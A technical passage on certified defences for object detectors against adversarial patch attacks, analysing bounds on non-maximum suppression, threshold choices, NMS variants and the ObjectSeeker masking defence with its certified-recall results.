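area bound − coarse bound = (1 − η) · |g \ m| / |m ∪ g|

The difference between the two bounds depends on how much of the object m misses. If m contains the whole object, the bounds are equal. In the example with m five pixels too far left and η = 0.6, the coarse bound is 0.905 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.505 and the bound from the areas is 0.524. With η = 0.45, the coarse bound is 0.355 and the bound from the areas is 0.381.

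The difference is never negative, so the area bound implies the coarse one. The area bound gives another proof of the triangle inequality, because its derivation works for arbitrary regions and η can be set to IoU(m, s).

### Boxes that are safe under pruning

A certificate has to cover two outcomes, since m may survive NMS or be replaced by s. Xiang and colleagues cover both by defining a pruning-safe box. When their definition is adapted to ordinary NMS and IoU, m is pruning-safe for g at threshold τ if the output contains a box of the right class whose IoU with g is at least τ, whatever other boxes enter the filter with m.

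The definition concerns sets of boxes, not images, so checking it doesn't require analysing the network. The attacker may add any number of boxes, remove every box except m, and assign any confidence to those that remain. If m is pruning-safe and certain to enter the filter, the object cannot disappear.

The area bound gives a simple test. A box m of the right class is pruning-safe if

(η|m| − |m \ g|) / |m ∪ g| ≥ τ

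If NMS deletes m, the output contains a suppressor s whose IoU with g is at least the left-hand side. If m survives, its IoU with g is (|m| − |m \ g|) / |m ∪ g|, which is also at least the left-hand side because η is at most 1. Either way, the output contains a correct box.

The test does not use the confidence of m. That confidence must reach ι for m to enter the filter, but raising it further does not change the guarantee, because the proof already allows the attacker to rank every other box above m. If several good boxes are sure to enter the filter, only one of them has to pass the test.

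At τ = 0.5, the box five pixels too far left is pruning-safe with η = 0.6 but not with η = 0.45. The failure at 0.45 comes from NMS itself rather than from a weakness in the proof. If the only other candidate is [−5, 40] × [0, 100] and it has the higher confidence, NMS deletes m and outputs a box whose IoU with the object is 0.381. It remains open whether any permitted change to the image could make the network produce that box. The definition of pruning safety omits this question by design, so a box can fail the test even though no real attack succeeds.

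The safe sets that Liu and colleagues use to verify YOLO are less strict on this point. They also require a box that fits the object and that no badly placed box can suppress, but this covers only suppressors within a computed range of the network's outputs. A box that is not pruning-safe can therefore still belong to a safe set if that range excludes the harmful suppressors.

ObjectSeeker's filter differs from plain NMS, so its proof needs another step. After deleting some boxes, its main version groups the remaining ones from masked images and, for each group, outputs one large box that covers it. Enlarging a box never lowers its IoA with the object, so the IoA guarantee still holds, but enlarging it can lower the IoU. For the boxes it certifies by IoU, the other version instead keeps the most confident box in each group, as NMS does.

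### When the area bound is too pessimistic

The derivation of the area bound allows s to be any shape. When the bound is positive, s attains it only if s lies inside m and contains all of m \ g. If m extends beyond the object on only one side, m \ g is a strip along one edge of m, and a rectangular slice starting at that edge meets both requirements. If m stays inside the object, any slice of m with the right area attains the bound.

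If m extends beyond g on two or more sides, no suitable slice exists, because the only rectangle inside m that contains all of m \ g is m itself, and m fits the object better than the worst case requires. The true worst rectangle then overlaps the object by more than the formula gives.

The table compares both bounds with the lowest IoU a rectangular suppressor can have with g = [0, 100] × [0, 100], for η = 0.6.

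| Position of m | IoU(m, g) | Coarse bound | Area bound | Worst rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 80] × [0, 100] | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| [−5, 95] × [0, 100] | 0.905 | 0.505 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| [0, 125] × [0, 100] | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| [−5, 95] × [−5, 95] | 0.822 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.485 |
| [−4, 104] × [−4, 104] | 0.857 | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.514 |

In the fourth row, m is five pixels off both horizontally and vertically, an ordinary error. The part of m outside the object is L-shaped. The worst rectangle covers the full width of m but only 60% of its height, so it contains one arm of the L and part of the other. Its IoU with the object is 0.485, and the formula gives 0.458.

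In the last row, m extends four pixels beyond the object on every side, so the part of m outside the object is a frame. Here the worst suppressor is larger than m. A box that contains m can have an area of up to 11,664/0.6 = 19,440 and still suppress it. Such a box also contains the whole object, so at that area its IoU with the object is 10,000/19,440 = 0.514. This m is therefore pruning-safe at τ = 0.5, but the area bound of 0.457 is too low to show this.

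Searching directly for the worst rectangle can recover the certificates that the loose bound misses. With m and g fixed, the search minimises over the four coordinates of s.

### What the bounds take for granted

The good box m must be present for every permitted change to the image. Running the detector once on the clean image does not establish this, because the attacker may target m itself. Masking out a patch solves the problem by removing the attacker's pixels before the network processes the image.

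If m can move, the certificate must use the lowest value of the bound over all positions m can take. Consider a box of the right size whose only error is a horizontal offset of d pixels from the 100-pixel object. With η = 0.6, the bound is (60 − d)/(100 + d), which stays at or above 0.5 for d up to about 6.7. A proof that m moves by no more than five pixels is therefore enough for τ = 0.5, while one that allows eight pixels gives a bound of only 0.481.

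The suppressor must also have the same class as m, as it always does in standard NMS. A filter that compares boxes across classes could replace a "pedestrian" box with a "bicycle" box. The geometric argument would still hold, so some box would remain near the object, but its label could be wrong. Xiang and colleagues count the overlap of two boxes with different labels as zero, so under their definition a mislabelled box does not detect the object.

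Finally, only kept boxes may delete others. *YOLACT* (2019) introduced *Fast NMS*, a variant that breaks this rule. It compares all pairs of boxes at once and deletes a box if any more confident box of its class overlaps it too much, even one that is itself deleted. This makes the method easy to run in parallel on a graphics card, but the suppressor of m may be missing from the output.

An attacker can exploit this with a chain of boxes. Take m = [−5, 95] × [0, 100] again, with η = 0.45, and add five boxes of the same height that all start at −5, with widths 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125. Narrower boxes have higher confidence, so m has the lowest. Each added box has an IoU of 0.5 with the next wider one, enough to delete it, and an IoU of at most 0.25 with any other wider box.

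Fast NMS deletes every box except the narrowest. That box ends at −1.875 and does not touch the object, so the detector misses the object completely. Greedy NMS also keeps the narrowest box and uses it to delete the box of width 6.25. The box of width 12.5 then survives and deletes the one of width 25, so the box of width 50 survives and deletes m. The box of width 50 has an IoU with the object of 4,500/10,500 = 0.43, above the guaranteed 0.381.

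Greedy NMS and Fast NMS behave almost identically on ordinary images, so clean accuracy does not show that Fast NMS loses the guarantee. *YOLACT* reports that, in its own code base, Fast NMS was 11.8 milliseconds faster than a greedy implementation and lowered mean average precision by only 0.1 points.

*Enhancing Geometric Factors in Model Learning and Inference for Object Detection* (2020) describes Cluster-NMS, which repeats the parallel comparison used in Fast NMS. After enough rounds, its output is the same as that of greedy NMS, so the bounds apply unchanged. Stopping after one round gives Fast NMS, so a certificate must account for the number of rounds as well as the filter. The same paper reports that the greedy filter in TorchVision, PyTorch's vision library, was faster than both Fast NMS and Cluster-NMS because its code is optimised.

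## Setting the suppression threshold and the rest of the filter

YOLO detectors often run NMS with η = 0.45, and researchers often count a box as correct at τ = 0.5. With these settings, no box is pruning-safe, not even one that fits the object exactly. If the attacker can place suppressors freely, a box can be pruning-safe only if η is at least τ.

### Why η must not be lower than τ

In the first example of a hiding attack, box A fits the object exactly at [0, 100] × [0, 100], and box D is at [35, 135] × [0, 100]. D therefore has an IoU of 0.481 with both A and the object. This is high enough for D to delete A at η = 0.45 but too low for D to count as correct at τ = 0.5, so no correct box remains. With η = 0.5, D cannot delete A, and both boxes reach the output.

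Other boxes fare no better than A when η is below τ. Let m be any candidate.

- If m is no larger than the object, the attacker can use a slice of m with a share η of its area. The slice's IoU with m is η, so it can delete m. It shares at most η|m| with the object, so its IoU with the object is at most η|m|/|g|, which is no more than η.
- If m is larger than the object, the attacker can surround m with a box 1/η times its size, provided the image has room. The IoU with m is again η, and the IoU with the object is at most η|g|/|m|, which is less than η.

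In both cases an incorrect box replaces m. Setting η equal to τ is barely enough, because then only a perfect box is safe. The gap between the two thresholds limits how much error m's position can have. Under the coarse bound from the previous section, the requirement is IoU(m, g) ≥ 1 + τ − η.

| η | IoU that m needs at τ = 0.5 | Sideways error allowed at τ = 0.5 | IoU that m needs at τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
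| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 pixels | impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.7 pixels | impossible |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 13.3 pixels | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 20 pixels | 0.9 |

The third column uses the sharper area bound, for a box of the right size on an object 100 pixels wide.

Whether η = τ works depends on how the software handles exact equality. If NMS deletes a box at an IoU of exactly η, and a correct detection needs an IoU strictly above τ, then setting η = τ fails even for a perfect box. The same rule applies to IoA guarantees, but at τ = 0, where any overlap counts, it allows every positive η.

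An IoU of 0.9 is hard for a detector to reach. *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection* (2018) measured how many objects in COCO had a box that good, using a detector with a ResNet50-FPN network. Such a box existed among the raw candidates for 39.7% of objects but remained after ordinary NMS for only 18.7%, so the filter deletes many well-placed boxes even without an attack. Because the certificate needs m only as a candidate, 39.7% is a rough ceiling on what the coarse bound could certify for that detector at η = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, even before accounting for an attack.

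A certificate that restricts which suppressors the network can produce may work with a lower η.

### What a high threshold costs

Raising η makes more boxes safe, but NMS then leaves more duplicates in the output, and each duplicate is a false detection. In the example with η = 0.5, the detector keeps the correct box A and also reports D.

In *Soft-NMS*, Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017) measured this loss of accuracy with R-FCN, a two-stage detector, on 5,000 COCO images. The table gives average precision in percent at two thresholds for counting a detection as correct.

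| η | Average precision at τ = 0.5 | Average precision at τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.9 | 38.2 |
| 0.4 | 52.4 | 38.4 |
| 0.5 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| 0.6 | 51.3 | 39.0 |
| 0.7 | 48.9 | 38.6 |
| 0.8 | 43.2 | 35.7 |

At τ = 0.5, the detector loses one point when η rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 3.3 points when it rises to 0.7 and nine when it rises to 0.8. Bodla and colleagues attribute the steep fall to detectors proposing far more boxes than there are objects, so a laxer filter lets through many more false positives than true ones. At τ = 0.7 the loss is smaller, but the certificate also requires a higher η. To tolerate boxes with an IoU of 0.9, it requires η = 0.8, which is about three points below the best setting.

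*Confluence* (2020) reports a similar range for another detector, RetinaNet, whose best thresholds on COCO lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Some later detectors work well with higher thresholds. In *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023) list defaults of 0.45 for YOLOv3, 0.50 for RetinaNet and 0.65 for YOLOX-L. When they searched from 0.40 to 0.90, YOLOX-L was most accurate at 0.7, so a threshold useful to the certificate does not reduce that detector's accuracy on their measure. But their measure averages over correctness thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which favours a higher η than average precision at 0.5 does. The trend is also not uniform, since EVA, a larger and newer model in the same comparison, did best at 0.50.

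Removing NMS would satisfy any certificate about missing objects, but it would sharply lower average precision. For Faster R-CNN, Gilg and colleagues measured 61.1% at τ = 0.5 with NMS and 17.7% without it.

### A separate filter for the certificate

ObjectSeeker avoids much of this conflict because its certified filter is separate from the detector's own NMS. It runs an ordinary detector, including its NMS, on the original image and on many partly masked copies. The certified filter, which gives the IoA bound, then uses boxes from the original image to delete boxes from the masked copies.

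Xiang and colleagues use η = 0.6 by default. They picked their settings on validation images so that clean average precision would drop by only about one point. With the YOLOR detector on VOC, lowering η raised clean average precision, because fewer surplus boxes got through, but reduced certified recall. Certified recall fell much more steeply when they required the output to cover more than a fifth of the object (τ = 0.2) than when any overlap was enough.

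The IoA bound explains the difference. If a mask hides half of the object, the detector may draw a box around the visible half, and the bound for that box is η/2. At τ = 0 the box passes for every positive η, but at τ = 0.2 it passes only if η is above 0.4. Such boxes are common on masked images, so lowering η at τ = 0.2 loses many objects that would still be certified at τ = 0.

The variant that certifies IoU uses η = 0.8 with τ = 0.5. Its clean average precision on VOC is 92.8%, against 94.3% for the undefended detector, a smaller drop than the R-FCN figures would suggest. The detector's own NMS has already removed the ordinary duplicates within each copy. The remaining duplicates are boxes for the same object from different copies. When the mask is far from the object, these boxes nearly coincide, so even a filter that deletes only near-identical boxes removes them.

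The detector's own NMS can keep its usual threshold. The certificate uses boxes from copies in which the mask covers the whole patch, so the attacker cannot affect suppression in those copies. Only the second filter compares those boxes with boxes the attacker may control, so only its threshold has to satisfy the rule.

### Settings that can void the proof

A suitable η is not enough if the rest of the filter differs from greedy NMS. The differences below have little effect on ordinary images, so they are easy to overlook.

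**Suppression across classes.** A filter that compares boxes across classes still leaves a box near the object, but no longer guarantees that the box has the correct label. Xiang and colleagues tested a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores labels when deleting boxes, which raised clean average precision on VOC from 92.9% to 93.2%. Precision rose because detectors confuse similar classes when part of an object is hidden, and this version removes the surplus boxes that result.

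Detectors often limit their output to the most confident boxes in an image. Bodla and colleagues allowed 400 per image on COCO and found that a limit of 100 lowered average precision by only 0.1 points. But an attacker can exploit the limit. If the detector may output 100 boxes, an attacker can create 100 false boxes elsewhere in the image with higher confidence than a correct box. The detector then drops the correct box even though it survived NMS.

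Crowding also happens without an attacker, and a high η makes it worse. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) found that with a high η, boxes of frequent classes used up the shared limit and accuracy on rare classes fell by 10.1 points, compared with 3.3 points when each class had a separate limit. Separate limits do not stop an attacker, who can fill the limit for the victim's class.

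A cap before NMS is just as harmful, since it may keep m from ever entering the filter. Two-stage detectors apply such a cap early. In the pipeline that Bodla and colleagues describe, the first stage keeps about 6,000 candidate regions and runs a separate NMS on them before the second stage classifies those that remain. A bound on the final NMS covers neither step, so the proof that m is present has to include both.

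The safe choice is a limit that the attacker cannot exceed, such as the 10,647 boxes that YOLOv3 always produces. But NMS then needs about 57 million comparisons per image in the worst case, which makes it easier for an attacker to slow the detector down.

Greedy NMS processes boxes from most to least confident. If a time limit stops it early and the software returns the boxes kept so far, the output may omit a correct box with modest confidence. An attacker can cause this by overloading the filter with candidates. A certificate for greedy NMS assumes that it runs to completion, so a system with a time limit also needs a proof that NMS always finishes in time.

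**Ties in confidence.** Devices break ties differently. This doesn't affect a pruning-safe box, which is safe under any ranking, but it matters for a certificate that relies on one box outranking another. Low-precision arithmetic makes ties more common. In the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so very confident boxes can receive the same score. If a parallel filter allows boxes of equal confidence to delete each other, both disappear, with no surviving suppressor.

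In Fast NMS, a deleted box can still delete others, so raising η does not protect against chains of boxes. The attacker only needs a longer chain. For example, with η = 0.9, an attacker can start from a perfect box 100 pixels wide and add seven boxes with the same left edge and height, each 0.9 times as wide as the one before and with higher confidence. Every box except the narrowest has an IoU of 0.9 with a more confident one, so Fast NMS deletes them all. The remaining box is 47.8 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.478 with the object. Greedy NMS would also keep the box that is 90 pixels wide.

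### Lowering scores instead of deleting boxes

Bodla and colleagues proposed Soft-NMS to avoid losing objects that stand close together. It selects boxes in the same greedy order, but when it selects a box M it lowers the scores of the overlapping boxes and leaves them in the running. They give two rules for the new score of a box b with score s:

- Linear: s becomes s · (1 − IoU(M, b)) if the IoU is at least a threshold, and otherwise stays the same.
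- Gaussian: s becomes s · exp(−IoU(M, b)²/σ), where a smaller σ means a harsher penalty.

With the Gaussian rule and σ = 0.5, R-FCN's average precision at τ = 0.5 was 52.7%, slightly above the best result for ordinary NMS. At τ = 0.8 it was 26.7%, while ordinary NMS reached at most 25.4%.

A filter that never deletes a box can still hide an object, because whoever uses the output has to ignore boxes with scores below some limit, and an attacker can push a correct box below it. Suppose A again fits the object exactly and has a score of 0.9. The attacker adds three boxes of the same size with scores of 0.99, shifted by 35 pixels to the right, to the left and upwards. Each has an IoU of 0.481 with A, so each multiplies A's score by 0.63. The three boxes overlap one another too little to fall behind A in the ranking. A's score falls to 0.57, then 0.36, then 0.22, which is below the usual YOLO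 limit of 0.25. All three attacking boxes remain above the limit, and none is correct at τ = 0.5.

One such box would not have removed A, whereas a single suppressor is enough under ordinary NMS with η = 0.45. Soft-NMS is therefore harder to attack in this example. It is also harder to certify. Under the Gaussian rule, every box that overlaps A, even slightly, adds to the penalty, so the loss of A no longer implies that the output contains a box with a known minimum IoU with A.

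That implication also holds under the linear rule. Suppose m starts with a score of at least ι and ends below it. The first box to lower m's score must have had at least m's original score when the filter selected it, and a selected box keeps its score. That box is therefore in the output with a score of at least ι, and its IoU with m is at least the threshold. Suppressors in ordinary NMS satisfy the same rule, so all the bounds apply with the linear threshold in place of η. Bodla and colleagues set that threshold to 0.3, which is too low for τ = 0.5, but the argument also holds for higher values.

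Gilg and colleagues replace NMS with a learned adjustment. It computes a new score for each box from the box's confidence and its highest IoU with any more confident box, using a curve fitted to labelled images. For Faster R-CNN, this gave a mean average precision of 41.4%, compared with 40.8% for NMS. For certification, it has the same flaw as Fast NMS. A more confident box can lower another box's score even when a third box has lowered its own, so a chain of such boxes can leave only a badly placed box with a high score. Gilg and colleagues also warn that scores can become unreliable when new images differ from those used for fitting, as attacked images do.

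### Enlarging the box

Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, proposes non-max-inclusion for detecting vehicles from laser-scanner data, and uses it only in the critical area close to the car. Like NMS, the method takes the most confident box and collects the remaining boxes that overlap it heavily. Instead of discarding those boxes, it outputs one large box that contains the whole group, then repeats with the boxes that are left. He argues that a cautious system should cover all the overlapping boxes because nobody knows in operation which one is right.

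Every candidate that passes ι lies inside some output box, so if m covers 90% of the object, the output covers at least 90%. This guarantee holds for any η and any ranking, and the rule η ≥ τ does not apply. In the first example, the output is [0, 135] × [0, 100], which contains the whole object.

The guarantee does not extend to IoU, since even boxes less confident than m can now lower it. Suppose η = 0.45 and the most confident box, A, matches the object exactly. Two less confident boxes of the same height, one from 0 to 220 and the other from −120 to 100, each have an IoU of 0.4545 with A, so both join its group. The output box is then 340 pixels wide, and its IoU with the object is only 0.29. Ordinary NMS would have returned A and deleted the other two.

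Whether that is acceptable depends on how automated the vehicle is. Cheng assumes a motion planner that adds a fixed safety margin around each box, so the vehicle may hit an object that extends beyond the margin. For highly automated driving, he treats missed objects as the safety problem and false alarms as a performance problem. For driver assistance, he reverses the priority because the driver remains in control and needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Outside the critical area, he keeps ordinary NMS.

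### Detectors without suppression

Duplicates arise largely from how detectors are trained. Most detectors match many predictions to each object during training, which rewards them for producing several boxes around it. DETR, a transformer-based detector, instead matches exactly one prediction to each object and treats the others as errors. It therefore learns to avoid duplicates and does not need NMS. When Gilg and colleagues added NMS to DETR, mean average precision rose only from 40.5% to 40.6%. Precision changed as little for Sparse R-CNN and CenterNet, two other detectors designed to work without NMS.

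For such a detector, a certificate against disappearance has to show that for every permitted image x′ there is a prediction i with

the right class, confidenceᵢ(x′) ≥ ι and IoU(bᵢ(x′), g) ≥ τ

Without non-maximum suppression, there is no suppression threshold η, and no other box can delete prediction i after the network has produced it. It is therefore enough to prove that one box keeps its class, confidence and position. This is close to the single-box stability in *VerifIoU*, with added conditions on class and confidence. If the detector outputs only its k highest-scoring predictions, the proof must also account for that limit.

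Without NMS, DETR still has to choose one box per object, and the network does this by letting its predictions influence one another. An attacker may weaken the good prediction by strengthening a badly placed one. With NMS, the geometry guarantees that a deleted box leaves a suppressor nearby, whatever the network does. No comparable rule limits where the surviving prediction lies when the choice happens inside the network, so the proof has to bound the network's scores and coordinates directly.

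The survey of certified detection in *LipSSD* (July 2026) includes no such proof for a full-sized detector. The formal verification it describes covers single-object detectors and a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in 128 × 128 pixel crops. According to the survey, these methods cannot yet be applied to large detection models and datasets. Specialised work on DETR or the newer YOLO models may exist outside that survey.

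Methods that treat the detector as a black box are easier to transfer. Median smoothing needs only the detector's output. Xiang and colleagues make no assumption about the detector inside ObjectSeeker, though the two they tested, YOLOR and a Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, both use NMS. With DETR, ObjectSeeker would still need its own filter to merge boxes from the masked copies, so η would again have to be at least τ.

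## Certifying against patches by masking the image

The bounds on suppressors are useful only if one good box enters the filter whatever the attacker does. A defender can obtain such a box against a patch attack by covering the patch before the detector runs. The defender does not know the patch's position, shape or size, so ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part blacked out.

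### Why some mask covers the whole patch

ObjectSeeker places k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced in each direction. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line blacked out. This gives 4k masked copies, or 120 at the default k = 30. Xiang and colleagues call the two sides "image halves", although most of the lines are off-centre and divide the image unequally.

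A line that does not cross the patch has the whole patch on one side, so one of its two masks covers the patch. In an image of 640 × 640 pixels with k = 30, the lines are 21 pixels apart, at 21, 42 and so on up to 630. Suppose a patch of 64 × 64 pixels extends from 300 to 364 in both directions. Blacking out everything to the right of the vertical line at 294 removes the patch and leaves 294 columns visible. Blacking out everything to the left of the line at 378 also removes it and leaves 262 columns. The horizontal line at 294 gives a mask that leaves a strip above the patch, and the one at 378 gives a mask that leaves a strip below it. Lines further from the patch also give masks that remove it, but those masks leave less of the image visible.

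Unless a patch spans almost the entire image in both directions, at least one mask covers it completely. The same fixed set of masks therefore works for patches of any shape, size and position, whereas earlier masking defences for image classifiers required the patch size to be known.

Let M be a mask that is 0 on the blacked-out part and 1 elsewhere. With the earlier notation for a patched image, x′ = x ⊙ r + x″ ⊙ (1 − r), a mask that covers the patch gives

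x′ ⊙ M = x ⊙ M

The attacked copy and the clean copy are the same image, so the detector returns the same boxes for both. The equation assumes that the patch does not change any other pixels. A bright patch that made a camera darken the rest of the picture would violate this assumption.

The method works better when more of the object stays visible. If the patch is well to the right of the object, some line runs between them, so one masked copy shows the whole object without the patch. If the patch is on the object, every mask that removes the patch also hides part of the object. For example, when an object extends from 232 to 432 in both directions and the same patch is near its centre, the best mask leaves 62 of the object's 200 columns, so the detector has to recognise the object from 31% of it. Even a line at every pixel would raise this only to 34%. In the experiments, too, certified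 recall rose with k but gained very little beyond k = 30.

### From 121 detector runs to one list of boxes

ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the original image. Xiang and colleagues call these boxes base boxes and those from the masked copies masked boxes. On a clean image the base boxes are better, but a patch can remove or alter any of them. The masked boxes include some that the attacker cannot influence, but ObjectSeeker cannot identify them because it cannot determine which masks cover the patch.

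Outputting every box would lose no good ones, but it might report one object dozens of times, and precision would be very low. ObjectSeeker therefore merges the boxes as follows.

1. Discard base boxes with a confidence below ι and masked boxes below a stricter threshold. For YOLOR on VOC, the stricter threshold is 0.8 + 0.2ι, which is 0.85 when ι = 0.25.
2. Delete a masked box if a base box of the same class covers more than a share η of it.
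3. Group the remaining masked boxes with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, which here links two boxes of a class when one covers more than 90% of the other. Replace each group with one box that encloses it.
4. Output the base boxes together with the boxes from step 3.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a motorbike. Without an attack, the detector finds the motorbike once in the unmasked image and eight times in masked copies, and ObjectSeeker deletes the eight masked boxes because they duplicate the base box. When an attacker hides the motorbike in the unmasked image, the base box disappears and only three masked boxes remain. Since they no longer duplicate a base box, ObjectSeeker keeps them and merges them into one.

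The attacker may instead create a false base box to delete the good masked boxes. The output then includes this false box, and the IoA bound determines how much of the object it must cover.

A patch can also interfere through the copies in which it remains visible, for example by producing an image-sized box in one of them. That box covers every masked box of its class, so DBSCAN puts them all in one group, and the output is a single box around the whole image. The IoA guarantee still holds, but the output no longer shows where the object is. DBSCAN's settings do not affect the guarantee, and they changed clean average precision by only about 0.2 points.

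The procedure also does not limit false detections. If a patch produces confident boxes in some copies and no base box covers them, they reach the output. Xiang and colleagues suggest classifying each output box again and removing those with inconsistent labels, but only as an empirical defence. This step could also undermine the certificate, because an attacker with a patch inside a good box could try to make the second classifier reject that box.

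### Checking every patch position

Certification is a separate program that the researchers run on labelled test images. It needs a clean image, the ground-truth box g of one object, and the set of patches to certify against, such as all squares that take up 1% of the image. It then runs this loop:

1. Take one possible patch region.
2. Find all masks that cover it completely.
3. In the clean copies with those masks, look for a box m of the right class that satisfies (η|m| − |m \ g|) / |g| > τ.
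4. If there is such a box, go on to the next patch region. If there is none, stop and report the object as uncertified.

The object is certified if every patch region passes the check in the loop. The program never has to construct an attack, because a masked copy without the patch is the same whether or not the image was attacked. The box m may come from a different copy for each patch region.

Suppose the patch is again near the centre of the 200-pixel object, and the detector draws a box exactly around the 62 visible columns. This box has an area of 12,400, all of it inside the object. With η = 0.6, the bound is 0.6 × 12,400/40,000 = 0.186, so the box is good enough at τ = 0 but not at τ = 0.2.

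A 64 × 64 patch has 332,929 possible positions in a 640 × 640 image, but the masked copies do not depend on the patch, so the loop needs only 120 detector runs for all positions and all objects in the image. Many positions are also equivalent. With lines 21 pixels apart, the positions fall into 784 groups, and the same masks cover every patch within a group.

Once deployed, ObjectSeeker runs without a ground-truth box or a patch size. But it cannot determine whether a particular pedestrian in a new street scene is certified, because that would require the pedestrian's true box and an image known to be free of patches. Certified recall is measured on a labelled test set, so its relevance to new street scenes depends on how closely they resemble the test scenes.

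### How many objects it certifies

The main results date from 2022 and appeared at a security conference in 2023. They are for one square patch covering 1% of the pixels, with k = 30, η = 0.6 and τ = 0. Xiang and colleagues ran YOLOR and the Swin-based Mask R-CNN on about 5,000 test images from each of VOC and COCO. They measured certified recall, which in the table includes the class label, at a clean recall of 80% on VOC and 60% on COCO.

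| Dataset and detector | Clean average precision, undefended | Clean average precision, ObjectSeeker | Certified recall, far patch | Certified recall, close patch | Certified recall, patch over the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Swin | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

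The defence lowers clean average precision by at most 1.4 points. It certifies more than half of the objects in VOC if the attacker cannot place the patch near them, but fewer than a quarter of objects in every row if the patch may be on the object.

Some of these failures are unavoidable because the patch can cover the object completely. On VOC, however, fewer than one object in ten can be covered this way. With YOLOR, certified recall for patches over the object is 62 points below clean recall, so most of the loss comes from objects that remain partly visible. Certified recall was higher for larger objects, particularly against patches placed over them.

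On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes with cars, pedestrians and cyclists, YOLOR reached a certified recall of 82.3% for far patches, 48.9% for close ones and 10.3% for patches over the object. The far-patch recall can exceed the clean recall of 80% because a box needs an IoU of 0.5 to count on clean images, while the certificate at τ = 0 accepts any overlap. The difference between clean and certified recall therefore understates what the detector loses.

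On COCO, lowering the confidence threshold ι stopped raising certified recall once clean recall exceeded 70%. The threshold for masked boxes has a fixed minimum, 0.7 for YOLOR on COCO, so lowering ι eventually adds only base boxes.

### Stricter overlap and other patches

At τ = 0, detecting a sliver of the object is enough. Xiang and colleagues also average certified recall over all values of τ. For YOLOR on VOC, this average is 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close patches and 4.35% for patches over the object.

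These averages look low partly because of the filter. The IoA bound cannot exceed η, so with η = 0.6, no object passes at τ = 0.6 or above, and the average can be at most 60% of the value at τ = 0.

| Patch position | Certified recall at τ = 0 | Highest possible average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 58.9% | 35.3% | 34.5% |
| Close | 46.7% | 28.0% | 25.7% |
| Over the object | 18.0% | 10.8% | 4.35% |

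For far patches, nearly every object certified at τ = 0 remains certified almost up to the limit of 0.6. For patches over the object, the measured average is only 40% of what the filter allows, because the good boxes often surround only part of the object. This may be enough for counting objects, but a robot that must steer around large obstacles needs a higher τ, at which the certificate covers very little for patches on the obstacle.

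The size of the patch matters less than its position. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed certified recall for far and close patches, but gradually lowered it for patches over the object. Shape also matters little. With rectangles of the same area as the square patch and aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, certified recall stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for patches over the object and changed by no more than 0.1 points for the other positions.

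Two patches are harder to certify against than one. If there is a patch on each side of an object, a single mask that removes both may have to hide the object as well. ObjectSeeker can handle this by combining masks in pairs. With k = 10 there are 40 masks and 820 distinct pairs (counting each mask paired with itself), so the detector has to run 820 times.

For two patches of 0.5% each, Xiang and colleagues report a certified recall of 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches over the object. These figures are weaker evidence than those for one patch because they come from only 200 images and the researchers checked only one in 2,500 pairs of positions, as an image can have more than 10¹¹ pairs. A certificate must cover every pair, so a full check could lower these estimates. Grouping equivalent positions, as in the example above, might make the full check feasible.

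### Certifying IoU when the patch is far away

The version of ObjectSeeker that certifies IoU applies the IoU filter only to masked boxes more than 5% of the image's width or height away from the mask, because the mask has probably not affected them. It merges nearer boxes by IoA, as before, because many of them surround only part of an object and overlap one another too little for an IoU filter to work.

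This is why the IoU guarantee applies only to far patches, which are more than 10% of the image away from the object. With k = 30, the lines are about 3.2% apart, so one of them passes between the patch and the object, leaving almost 7% between the line and the object. The box around the object can therefore be slightly too large and still satisfy the 5% rule.

At τ = 0.5, certified recall on VOC is 48.3% with YOLOR and 34.9% with Swin, and on COCO it is 37.8% and 28.6%. Under the IoA criterion, Swin was clearly ahead of YOLOR on VOC. Xiang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that Swin finds more objects in the masked copies but places its boxes less accurately, and the IoU certificate requires accurately placed boxes. Xiang and colleagues consider IoU guarantees for close patches and patches over the object significantly harder and leave them to future work.

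### Running cost

At k = 30, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. The runs are independent, so several graphics cards can share them. With k = 10 and images of 1,280 pixels, one card took 771 milliseconds per VOC image, and eight cards took 117. Reducing the images to 640 pixels cut the eight-card time to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second.

Certified recall fell from 58.8% to 58.4% with the smaller images, but it dropped to 41.2% at 320 pixels. Xiang and colleagues do not state the patch position for these three figures, but the first is almost identical to the far-patch result at k = 30, so they may all be for far patches. Far patches need few lines because any line between the patch and the object is enough. The fast configuration may not work as well for patches on the object, where the spacing of the lines determines how much of the object remains visible.

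Eight graphics cards are a lot of hardware for a car, so the researchers suggest applying the defence to only some video frames, or to recorded footage that doesn't need real-time analysis.

### DetectorGuard, which raises an alarm

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), the first certified defence against hiding patches, left the ordinary detector unchanged and compared its output with that of a second network, which a patch can influence only locally.

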